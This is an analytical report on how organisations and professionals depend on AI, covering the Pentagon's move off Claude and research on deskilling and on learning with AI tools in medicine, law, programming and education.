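The Pentagon missed its own deadline for moving classified AI work off Anthropic's products. On 10 September, 188 days after the order, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven, an intelligence platform run by Palantir, had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using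 Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC report, attributes the delay to Claude being embedded in several systems. It says the work finished about two months after an end-of-August target, although 5 October is only five weeks after that date.

Replacing Claude therefore took about seven months. This is stronger evidence than DoorDash's estimate of six months for one Chinese model, because the Pentagon actually made the move. But the figure measures migration rather than recovery, since the Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements and its staff never faced a sudden loss. The Pentagon also replaced Claude with other AI models, so the case doesn't show whether its analysts could work without any.

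There is little evidence on how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he was defending his own department's decision. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features on GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models either.

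Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon has lost Claude but now uses several other models, so it may have more usable options than it did in February.

Two courts have since ruled on the designation under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). This ruling blocked wider measures against Anthropic, including an order for federal agencies to cut ties, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could continue removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani,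 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

### Lost speed and lost ability

Counting output can hide the most serious kind of dependence. Suppose two radiologists each read 40 scans a day with AI and find 90% of tumours. With the AI switched off, the first reads only 20 scans a day but still finds 90%. The second still reads 40 but finds only 70%, even with unlimited time. A count of scans would show a loss only for the first radiologist, whose slower pace a clinic can make up for by hiring another reader or accepting a delay. It would not show that the second can no longer do the job safely without AI.

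A test can separate the two by giving people two sets of similar tasks, one with the usual time limit and one with as long as they need. If quality recovers with more time, the problem is speed. The tasks in the two sets should not be identical, so that people can't rely on remembered answers.

The Italian studies mostly measured the amount of work, so they are limited evidence about ability. A partial exception is Bonabi and colleagues' finding that developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban. Some may have been unable to use an unfamiliar language without ChatGPT, while others may have waited until the ban ended. The result is also statistically weak, so it is at best a hint. The cases of accountants who lost their software and call-centre staff who worked through outages are more direct tests of skill.

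### Tests an organisation can run

An organisation can test its dependence without waiting for a ban by switching off its AI for a day in a few randomly chosen teams and comparing their output and error rates with those of teams that kept it. Staff who know the date in advance may finish their hardest work beforehand, so a surprise test is more informative. Where mistakes are dangerous, a clinic can have radiologists read scans unaided and then run the software before anyone acts on the result.

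Drills also show whether manual procedures still work, which an organization can't learn just by checking that they are written down. A procedure that nobody has followed for two years may refer to forms or databases that no longer exist, or to a colleague who has left.

Managers need a recovery-time target to judge a drill, such as reaching 90% of normal output by the third day. The first firm in the earlier example would meet this target, but the second would not reach 90% until day 28. An organisation that met its target in six of eight drills would have a pass rate of 75%, though it could raise that figure just by choosing an easier target. Short drills can't test a long recovery, so a firm that needs 40 days to recover would learn only that it had failed.

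Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether an organisation could return decisions to humans, which they call benchmarking reversibility capacity. This is more demanding than a drill, in which staff only have to cope until the AI comes back. Moon and Boudreaux argue that this capacity requires expertise, institutional knowledge and "deliberative infrastructure", which presumably includes the committees and procedures through which people reach decisions together.

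Dividing the work staff could do unaided, at an acceptable standard, by the normal workload gives a partial measure of this capacity. Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 scans a week and has three radiologists who can each safely read 200 a week without AI. Its unaided capacity is 600 scans, or 60%. The clinic might pass a one-day drill by postponing routine scans, but it could not return to human reading permanently without two more radiologists. If no one is training new radiologists, unaided capacity will fall as the current three retire.

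A sudden and complete loss of AI is a good measure of dependence because people have to try working without it. A well-designed drill is nearly as good. Italy's ban is only a partial measure because developers had substitutes and ways around it, and the June 2026 withdrawal is a poor one. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is useful for measuring how long migration takes, but it is a poor measure of dependence on AI in general.

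The Italian studies get a good grade for attribution on their overall finding that losing ChatGPT had at most a modest effect on output, because both had comparison groups and the developers did not choose the ban. Their findings on novices get a partial grade because the two studies found opposite results. The Pentagon's delay also gets a partial grade. Claude's place in several systems is a plausible cause, but there is only one case and no comparison.

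## Loss of skills that professionals already had

A clinic's capacity for unaided work can fall even if all its radiologists stay, because each of them may become worse at reading scans alone. Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance caused by earlier use of AI. Researchers can estimate it with the same kind of comparison as in the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban, subtracting the change in unaided performance among comparable non-users from the change among AI users:

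Effect of AI use = (U₁ − U₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here U₀ and U₁ are the users' unaided scores before and after a period of AI use, and C₀ and C₁ are the comparison group's scores at the same times. A negative result means deskilling, and a positive one means that people learned from using AI. Suppose radiologists at one clinic found 80% of tumours before they had AI, and 74% a year later with the AI switched off. At a similar clinic without AI, the figure fell from 80% to 78%, perhaps because both clinics were seeing harder cases. The estimated effect of AI is −6 − (−2) = −4 percentage points, whereas researchers with data from only the first clinic would have estimated −6.

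Everyday results with AI can hide such a loss. Suppose the software flags 90% of tumours, and the radiologist accepts those flags and finds 80% of the tumours it misses. Together they find 98%. If the radiologist's detection rate for the missed tumours then falls by a quarter, to 60%, the combined rate falls by only two percentage points, to 96%. For this reason, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) warn in *When AI performs, what remains?* that productivity figures don't show what people could still do without the system.

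### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

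The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after, on days when the AI was off. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Their detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the earlier rate. Bengio and colleagues summarised this percentage-point difference as a 6% fall.

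The study also reports an odds ratio of 0.69, with a range of 0.53 to 0.89, after adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms. This ratio is the odds of finding an adenoma after AI divided by the odds before, so 1 would mean no change. The odds are the chance of finding an adenoma divided by the chance of finding none.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the data, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have differed in ways the records didn't capture, and busier doctors may have worked faster. The study can't rule out faster work because it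 has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the patients seen without AI in the second period had been randomly assigned to that group.

The recorded differences between patients seem less important. The second group had more men (45% against 38%), who tend to have more adenomas, but it was also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. Adjusting for such differences changed the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69.

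The decline was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. The men's decline was small enough to be chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the detections lost relative to each group's earlier rate. The two centres with the highest initial rates also fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for ordinary results to follow unusually high ones.

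Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find genuine skill loss hard to reconcile with the study's secondary outcomes, which did not fall significantly. One of these outcomes supports that objection only weakly, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The result for advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, supports the objection better, since doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. These growths are so rare that the data are consistent with a change of about half in either direction, but the doctors may mainly have been missing less dangerous ones.

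With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. AI seems to have raised the detection rate by 2.9 percentage points compared with AI-off days in the same months, but lowered it by 3.1 points compared with the months before AI was introduced. The second difference is within the margin of error. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because earlier AI use had already made the doctors in the comparison groups worse at finding adenomas. Zhou replies that testing this would require finding out which doctors in those trials had used AI before.

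Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also treats the study as preliminary, classing evidence from a single before-and-after study as a "signal", one step below a demonstrated effect.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The trial measured how often they found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) 5 mm or larger. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

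The six experienced doctors, who had each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after the AI was removed. Between the first and last phases, the rate fell for three of the doctors and rose for the other three. The odds ratio between those phases was 0.93, with a 95% range of 0.76 to 1.12.

This result does not prove that nothing changed, because the trial is compatible with a fall in the detection rate of about 5 percentage points as well as with a rise of more than 2. A detection rate of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.283 / 0.717, or 0.395. Multiplying these odds by the odds ratio's lower limit of 0.76 gives 0.300, which converts back to a rate of 0.300 / 1.300, or about 23%. The same calculation with the upper limit gives about 31%.

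The Norwegian range, which starts at 0.76, narrowly excludes a fall as large as the main Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Polish estimate is uncertain too, and the two ranges overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. A rough calculation suggests that if the true effects were identical, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 7% of the time.

The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then dropped to 36.3% without it. Comparing each doctor with themselves removes most of the apparent 4.4-point improvement between the first and last phases, and the odds ratio between those phases was only 1.03. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, so they pulled the group's average down less than before.

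### Why the two studies may differ

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm, sized by eye |
| Time of the second test | AI-off days while AI was still in use | After the AI had gone |
| Detection rate | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
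| Odds ratio (95% range) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise the timing of the second test. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once people work without AI all the time. Such fading would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

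The amount of exposure to AI also suggests a change in attention. The Polish data include 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies, about 39 per doctor, though the doctors probably also used AI in examinations the study left out. The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged about 180 each. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma after a few dozen assisted procedures, but they could easily get into the habit of waiting for the software to point one out.

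The outcome measures could also explain part of the difference. If doctors who are used to AI search less carefully for tiny growths, the Polish study would show a fall and the Norwegian trial, which excluded growths under 5 mm, would not. The steady rate of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation. Judging size by eye adds error, which makes a real change harder to detect.

The Norwegian trial had no comparison group either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. For the experienced group, colonoscopies in the last phase took place on average almost ten months after those in the first. Any improvement from practice over that time could have hidden a small loss of skill, though doctors with this much experience probably had little left to learn.

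A third study followed doctors at one centre for three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about this work by Okumura and colleagues, reports no decline in unaided detection across more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even when working without AI. However, the research team included developers of the software, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors' performance may change over three years for reasons other than AI.

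Together, the studies make it plausible that doctors who normally use AI see a temporary fall of a few percentage points when they have to work without it. They provide little evidence of a lasting loss, though a small one remains possible. The Polish result is therefore more relevant to a clinic facing a sudden outage, while the Norwegian result offers some reassurance to one planning to give up AI permanently.

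### Lawyers, call-centre staff and programmers

The best-designed study of experienced professionals comes from law. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, randomly gave some patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant for three months. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part and 91 completed every stage. Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had used AI. Drafts by lawyers with AI were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90. (For a typical bell-shaped spread of scores, 0.38 standard deviations would move an average lawyer ahead of about 65% of colleagues.)

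At the end of an experiment on patent lawyers working with AI, all the lawyers reviewed and marked up a patent draft without it. According to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the experiment, senior lawyers who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not, which is the opposite of deskilling. Juniors showed no average gain, but only 24 took this test, seven of them in the comparison group.

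Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about cause than either colonoscopy study, although almost a third of the lawyers did not finish. The experiment tested reviewing, but the AI had helped with drafting. Lawyers could become better at spotting faults in a draft while getting slower at writing one from scratch. Google provided the funding and the tool, and six of its researchers worked on the study.

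Call-centre staff also seem to have learned from AI. Riva and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, trained on conversations by top performers, increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. During outages, agents worked more slowly than they did with the assistant, but still faster than before they first used it.

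Evidence from other professions is thinner. For software, Margondai and colleagues found only industry usage data and programmers' own reports. Anthropic's randomised trial with programmers tested how well they learned something new, not whether they kept the skills they already had. In medicine, Sánchez's review draws on nine main studies, and only the Polish study tested doctors' unaided skill after a period of AI use. The review's radiology studies tested how well people read scans with AI, including when the AI was wrong.

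Surveys can't show whether professionals have lost skills, because people can worry about a loss that hasn't happened or fail to notice a real decline. In one survey, cited in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

### Accountants, pilots and calculators

Older kinds of automation have had longer to affect people's skills. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software did not use AI, and the study covers a single group, but it shows how much people may forget after years without practice, which a few months of colonoscopies can't show.

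The evidence from pilots is more mixed. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite a different aviation study as evidence that heavy automation does reduce manual flying skill. Both findings matter for testing, because a pilot who can still land smoothly might not notice that an instrument has failed.

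Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. These results count against the idea that any tool that does mental work for people makes them worse at it. They are less informative about professionals, because students use calculators in lessons designed to teach them mathematics, while a radiologist uses AI to get through the day's scans.

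Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might differ from calculators because it can compose people's thoughts for them, while earlier tools took over only storage and arithmetic. They present this as a hypothesis with limited early support.

### When a lost skill is a lost option

Losing a skill is sometimes harmless. Few accountants can still add long columns of figures quickly by hand, but calculators are cheap, reliable and sold by many suppliers, so a broken one is easy to replace. Losing a skill is also worthwhile if it frees time for something more valuable. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who leave the constant search for growths to AI might focus more on inspecting hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter.

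A clinic may accept some loss of unaided skill in return for better results. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut reading workload by 44%. The reported results don't show what happened to the radiologists' unaided skill, but patients could have been better off even if it had declined.

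Losing a skill removes an option when the skill was the fallback. During a cloud outage, for example, the clinic falls back on radiologists reading scans without AI. It needs only enough radiologists who can do this to handle urgent scans. But a radiologist who loses the skill has fewer options even if the clinic copes, because they can no longer take a job at a hospital without AI.

The clinic also needs the skill to check the AI. In the example at the start of this section, the software misses 100 of every 1,000 tumours. A radiologist who can find 80% of those leaves 20 undetected, while one who can find only 60% leaves 40. The number of missed cancers doubles on an ordinary working day, with no outage at all. It also becomes harder for the clinic to switch suppliers, since its staff are less able to judge whether a competitor's software is better. (Staff may also approve the AI's output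 without using the skill they still have, which is a separate problem.)

The loss matters less if the skill returns quickly with practice. Neither colonoscopy study measured recovery time, although the Norwegian result is consistent with a quick recovery.

### Testing professionals without AI

The most direct indicator is a regular test of professionals working without AI on a random sample of cases. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of work with the AI off. Riva and colleagues also want organisations to measure unaided competence, but to use the results to monitor the organisation rather than judge individual workers.

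For a clinic that reads breast scans, the test could work as follows:

1. Every six months, select past scans at random from patients whose diagnosis is now certain, and include enough with tumours to measure detection.
2. Have each radiologist read some of them without AI, under normal time limits, and then read a similar set with AI.
3. Record tumours missed, false alarms and reading time, because a radiologist can find more tumours simply by flagging more scans.
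4. Give the same test to radiologists who don't use AI, and subtract their change from that of the users.

Once everyone has AI, it is difficult to find a comparison group for measuring skill loss. A hospital group can solve this by introducing the software at half its clinics first and testing staff at all of them before and after. The clinics still waiting for the software serve as the comparison group.

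The test also needs enough cases. Researchers need about 820 colonoscopies in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, because most patients have no adenoma to find. Researchers need fewer cases if they use scans with known tumours. About 200 such scans per round, or 67 for each of three radiologists, are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80% across the clinic, but 67 are too few to judge one radiologist.

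People may concentrate harder during a test than on an ordinary day. A good score would then show that they still have the skill, but not that they would use it during an outage. Randomly chosen AI-off days, like those in Poland, come closer to normal working conditions. A clinic can use both, and if its staff did much better on the test than on AI-off days, that would suggest they have lost attention rather than ability.

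The Polish study still gets a good grade for measurement, despite the missing withdrawal times. Regular tests of the same work done without AI would also get a good grade. The Norwegian trial gets a partial grade because it left out small growths, and the lawyers' experiment gets a partial grade because it tested a different task from the one the AI had helped with.

For attribution, the Polish study keeps its partial grade. The Norwegian trial, which also lacked a comparison group, gets a partial grade too, as does the accountants' case, which is evidence about automation in general and not about AI. Only the finding that senior lawyers improved gets a good grade, with some doubt because some people dropped out.

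## Skills that learners fail to acquire

The Polish doctors had decades of practice before AI arrived. A trainee who starts at the clinic today may use AI from the first day and never learn to read scans alone. This closes off the same options as losing the skill would, though it isn't deskilling, because the trainee never had the skill.

### Testing what people would have learned

Suppose new trainees find 40% of tumours. After a year of practice without AI they find 75%, but after a year of practice with AI they find only 65% when working alone. A before-and-after test of the AI group would show a gain of 25 percentage points. Only a comparison with the trainees who practised without AI would show that the AI group scored 10 points lower than it would have otherwise.

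To measure this shortfall, researchers randomly assign learners to practise with or without AI, then test everyone without it. The effect of AI on learning is the AI group's average score minus the other group's.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposal for studying AI-assisted fact-checking, adds three requirements that apply more widely. The test should use new problems, and it should come after a delay, because people may soon forget what they have just practised. Where possible, a third group should do no extra practice. If such a group of trainees found 45% of tumours, the AI group would still have learned something from practising with AI, though less than it would have from ordinary practice.

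### Experiments in which AI reduced learning

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly 1,000 high-school students different help with maths practice. Some used an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a guided tutor based on the same model, and a comparison group had only their books and notes. The tutor's prompt included the correct solutions, common mistakes and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer. In each of four 90-minute sessions at a Turkish school, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on similar problems. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes this design.

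The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the comparison group, while the tutor group scored about the same. These percentages are relative to low scores. The comparison group averaged 32 out of 100, and the chatbot group scored 5.4 points lower, with a 95% range of about 1 to 10 points. The tutor group's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2.

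The chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Its logical errors lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If students had been learning the chatbot's faulty methods, they should have repeated them in the exam, so Bastani and colleagues conclude that most were copying. Students most often messaged the chatbot to ask for the answer. Those who used it also didn't think they had learned less, which suggests that student surveys would not detect the problem.

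*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers who regularly used the Python language but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. The AI group was not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, so the second average may have been closer to 65%. Either way, the AI group scored about a quarter lower, a larger relative shortfall than the 17% in the Turkish exam.

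The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin suggest that fixing these errors taught people how Trio works. The size of the effect is uncertain. An experiment with 26 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it.

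In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 participants to test whether people give up more easily after using AI. In two of them, they asked US adults to solve a series of fraction problems. A randomly selected group had an AI assistant that had been given the correct answers, but they lost access to it without warning before the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

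In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the group without AI solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and AI users could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group.

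The second experiment fixed this by checking people's ability before anyone had AI. The AI group scored 71% and the comparison group 77%, a smaller gap than before but still statistically significant. The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the comparison group 7%, a difference within the margin of error. Liu and colleagues report a similar overall pattern for reading comprehension in their third experiment. The evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores.

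These adults had presumably learned fractions at school, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so some of the fall may reflect less effort rather than a failure to learn. The Polish doctors may likewise have become less attentive rather than less skilled.

### People who choose AI may differ from those who don't

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 adults to solve logic puzzles by putting six objects in order. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one object for a small deduction from the score. The researchers randomly assigned people to have no button, one with a smaller deduction or one with a larger deduction, then removed the button and tested everyone again.

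People who had pressed the help button later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. These groups were not randomly assigned, because people with a button chose whether to use it, and 33 of the 82 never did. People who find puzzles hard may ask for more help and also do worse later, even if the help does no harm.

The randomly assigned groups showed a smaller effect. In the final test, all three were equally accurate, but the group with cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group with no hints. Its rate of correct placements also rose less from the start, by 1.32 per minute compared with 1.95, though this difference was significant only by a lenient standard.

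Comparing people by whether they chose to use AI can be misleading, as Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows. People in the AI group who said they had not used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group. Neither group had used AI, so the gap probably reflects the kind of person who declines help.

### Experiments in which learners kept their gains

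*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the main contrary result, from an experiment with 211 students at a US college. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half could use any AI tool, and about 70% of that half did. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, students allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

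Some students broke the rules during the first test, and more of them were in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking explains about a fifth of the initial gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second test. The essays that the AI group wrote without AI a week later also received higher marks, but the difference again narrowly missed significance.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.08 to 0.29. They caution that many studies in this field test specially designed tutors, so the average may not apply to the chatbots students normally use.

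AI can also give people a new way to learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an experiment with 274 people, which found no significant difference in learning gains between those given maths hints written by ChatGPT and those given hints written by human tutors. If a chatbot can do part of a tutor's job, someone who can't afford a tutor gains an option.

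The best evidence from ordinary work is Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work*, the call-centre study mentioned earlier. Customer-support agents kept some of their gains when their AI assistant went down. While using the assistant, less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, whereas the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The outages showed how agents performed in their real jobs without the assistant, but it was introduced in stages rather than assigned at random, so the study provides weaker causal evidence than a randomised trial would.

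Other experiments found no clear effect on learning. Trattner describes a decision-making study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it but had no detectable effect on their skill afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a 117-person study in which ChatGPT improved students' essays but made no detectable difference to what they knew.

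Fan cites reviews of the wider literature that find a short-term boost from AI but are uncertain whether it transfers to new problems. The reviews also find that only a small minority of studies provide strong causal evidence.

The main experiments are easier to compare in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that the AI group did worse without AI than the comparison group.

| Experiment | What people learned or practised | When the unaided test took place | Effect of AI |
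|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | School maths | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | School maths | Same session | −0.01 |
| Shen and Tamkin | A new programming tool | Immediately | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Facts and concepts | Immediately | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Facts and concepts | One week later | +0.21 |

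### Why the results differ

The best-tested explanation is that people learn less when they copy answers than when they ask for explanations. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that gave all learners the same AI model but steered some, chosen at random, away from copying. In four of them, the steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't improve their exam results.

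Guidance from a chatbot can also fail. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), an experiment on learning to program, students who used a chatbot designed to act as a teacher averaged 49.8 on a later test, while those who used a plain one averaged 61.5. Individual scores varied widely, so the difference may be due to chance. The Turkish tutor differed from the chatbot both in withholding answers and in having the correct solutions, so that experiment can't show which mattered more. Liu and colleagues' assistant had the right answers, however, and their results suggest that an AI can do harm without making mistakes.

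Steering learners does not control what they do. As Fan points out, a learner can use hints passively or check a complete answer carefully, and none of the experiments in Fan's review randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves. The evidence on that comes from comparing people who chose for themselves how to use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz, while those who relied on the AI to write or fix their code averaged 24% to 39%. But each pattern of use included only two to seven people, and the more curious programmers may have learned more anyway.

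A second possible explanation is that the support agents learned from feedback on real cases. An agent who sends a suggested reply soon sees whether it solved the customer's problem, and can revise the next one. None of these experiments tested this explanation by varying the feedback from real work. Showing people the right answer doesn't seem to be enough. Liu and colleagues showed everyone the correct solution after a mistake, and the AI group still did worse, perhaps because people who copied correct answers made few mistakes to learn from.

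Immediate tests have shown both losses and gains, so the delay before the test can't by itself explain the split in results. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gain fell by almost half within a week, but the change was within the margin of error. They tested the same students twice. Randomly assigning students to different delays would have separated the effect of waiting from that of taking an earlier test.

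Time spent studying may matter more. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and most students used all of it. Students at home can stop as soon as the AI has produced an answer. A study by Strömberg and colleagues, which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, offers some support for this explanation. According to Trattner, AI users scored higher on homework but lower on closed-book exams. Contractor and Reyes add that the loss was concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got the same exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues did not randomly assign AI use or homework time, so the explanation is promising but still needs a direct test.

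### Few studies follow learners for months

Most of these experiments tested people within an hour or two of practice, so they show little about whether someone can do a job a year later. A programmer who scores 50% on a quiz about Trio can still learn it next week. The loss becomes serious if this happens with every new tool for several years, but no experiment has followed people long enough to find out.

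Fan reports one randomised study with a longer delay. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had used traditional methods. The experiment on patent lawyers lasted three months, but few juniors took its final test. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised trial with customer-service agents at Alibaba, leaves long-term learning and deskilling to future research.

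AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but the records don't show what users can do without AI. Experiments test this directly, but the ones Fan reviewed had at most about 1,000 participants. Fan proposes combining the two by asking users for permission to link their records to tests they later take without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

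A study of whether AI keeps trainee radiologists from acquiring skills would need about 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability. That is far more trainees than any clinic has, but a national training programme could run the study by letting a random half of its new radiologists use AI from the start and the other half only after a year. Testing both groups without AI at the end of that year, and again two years later, would show whether early users fell behind and whether they caught up.

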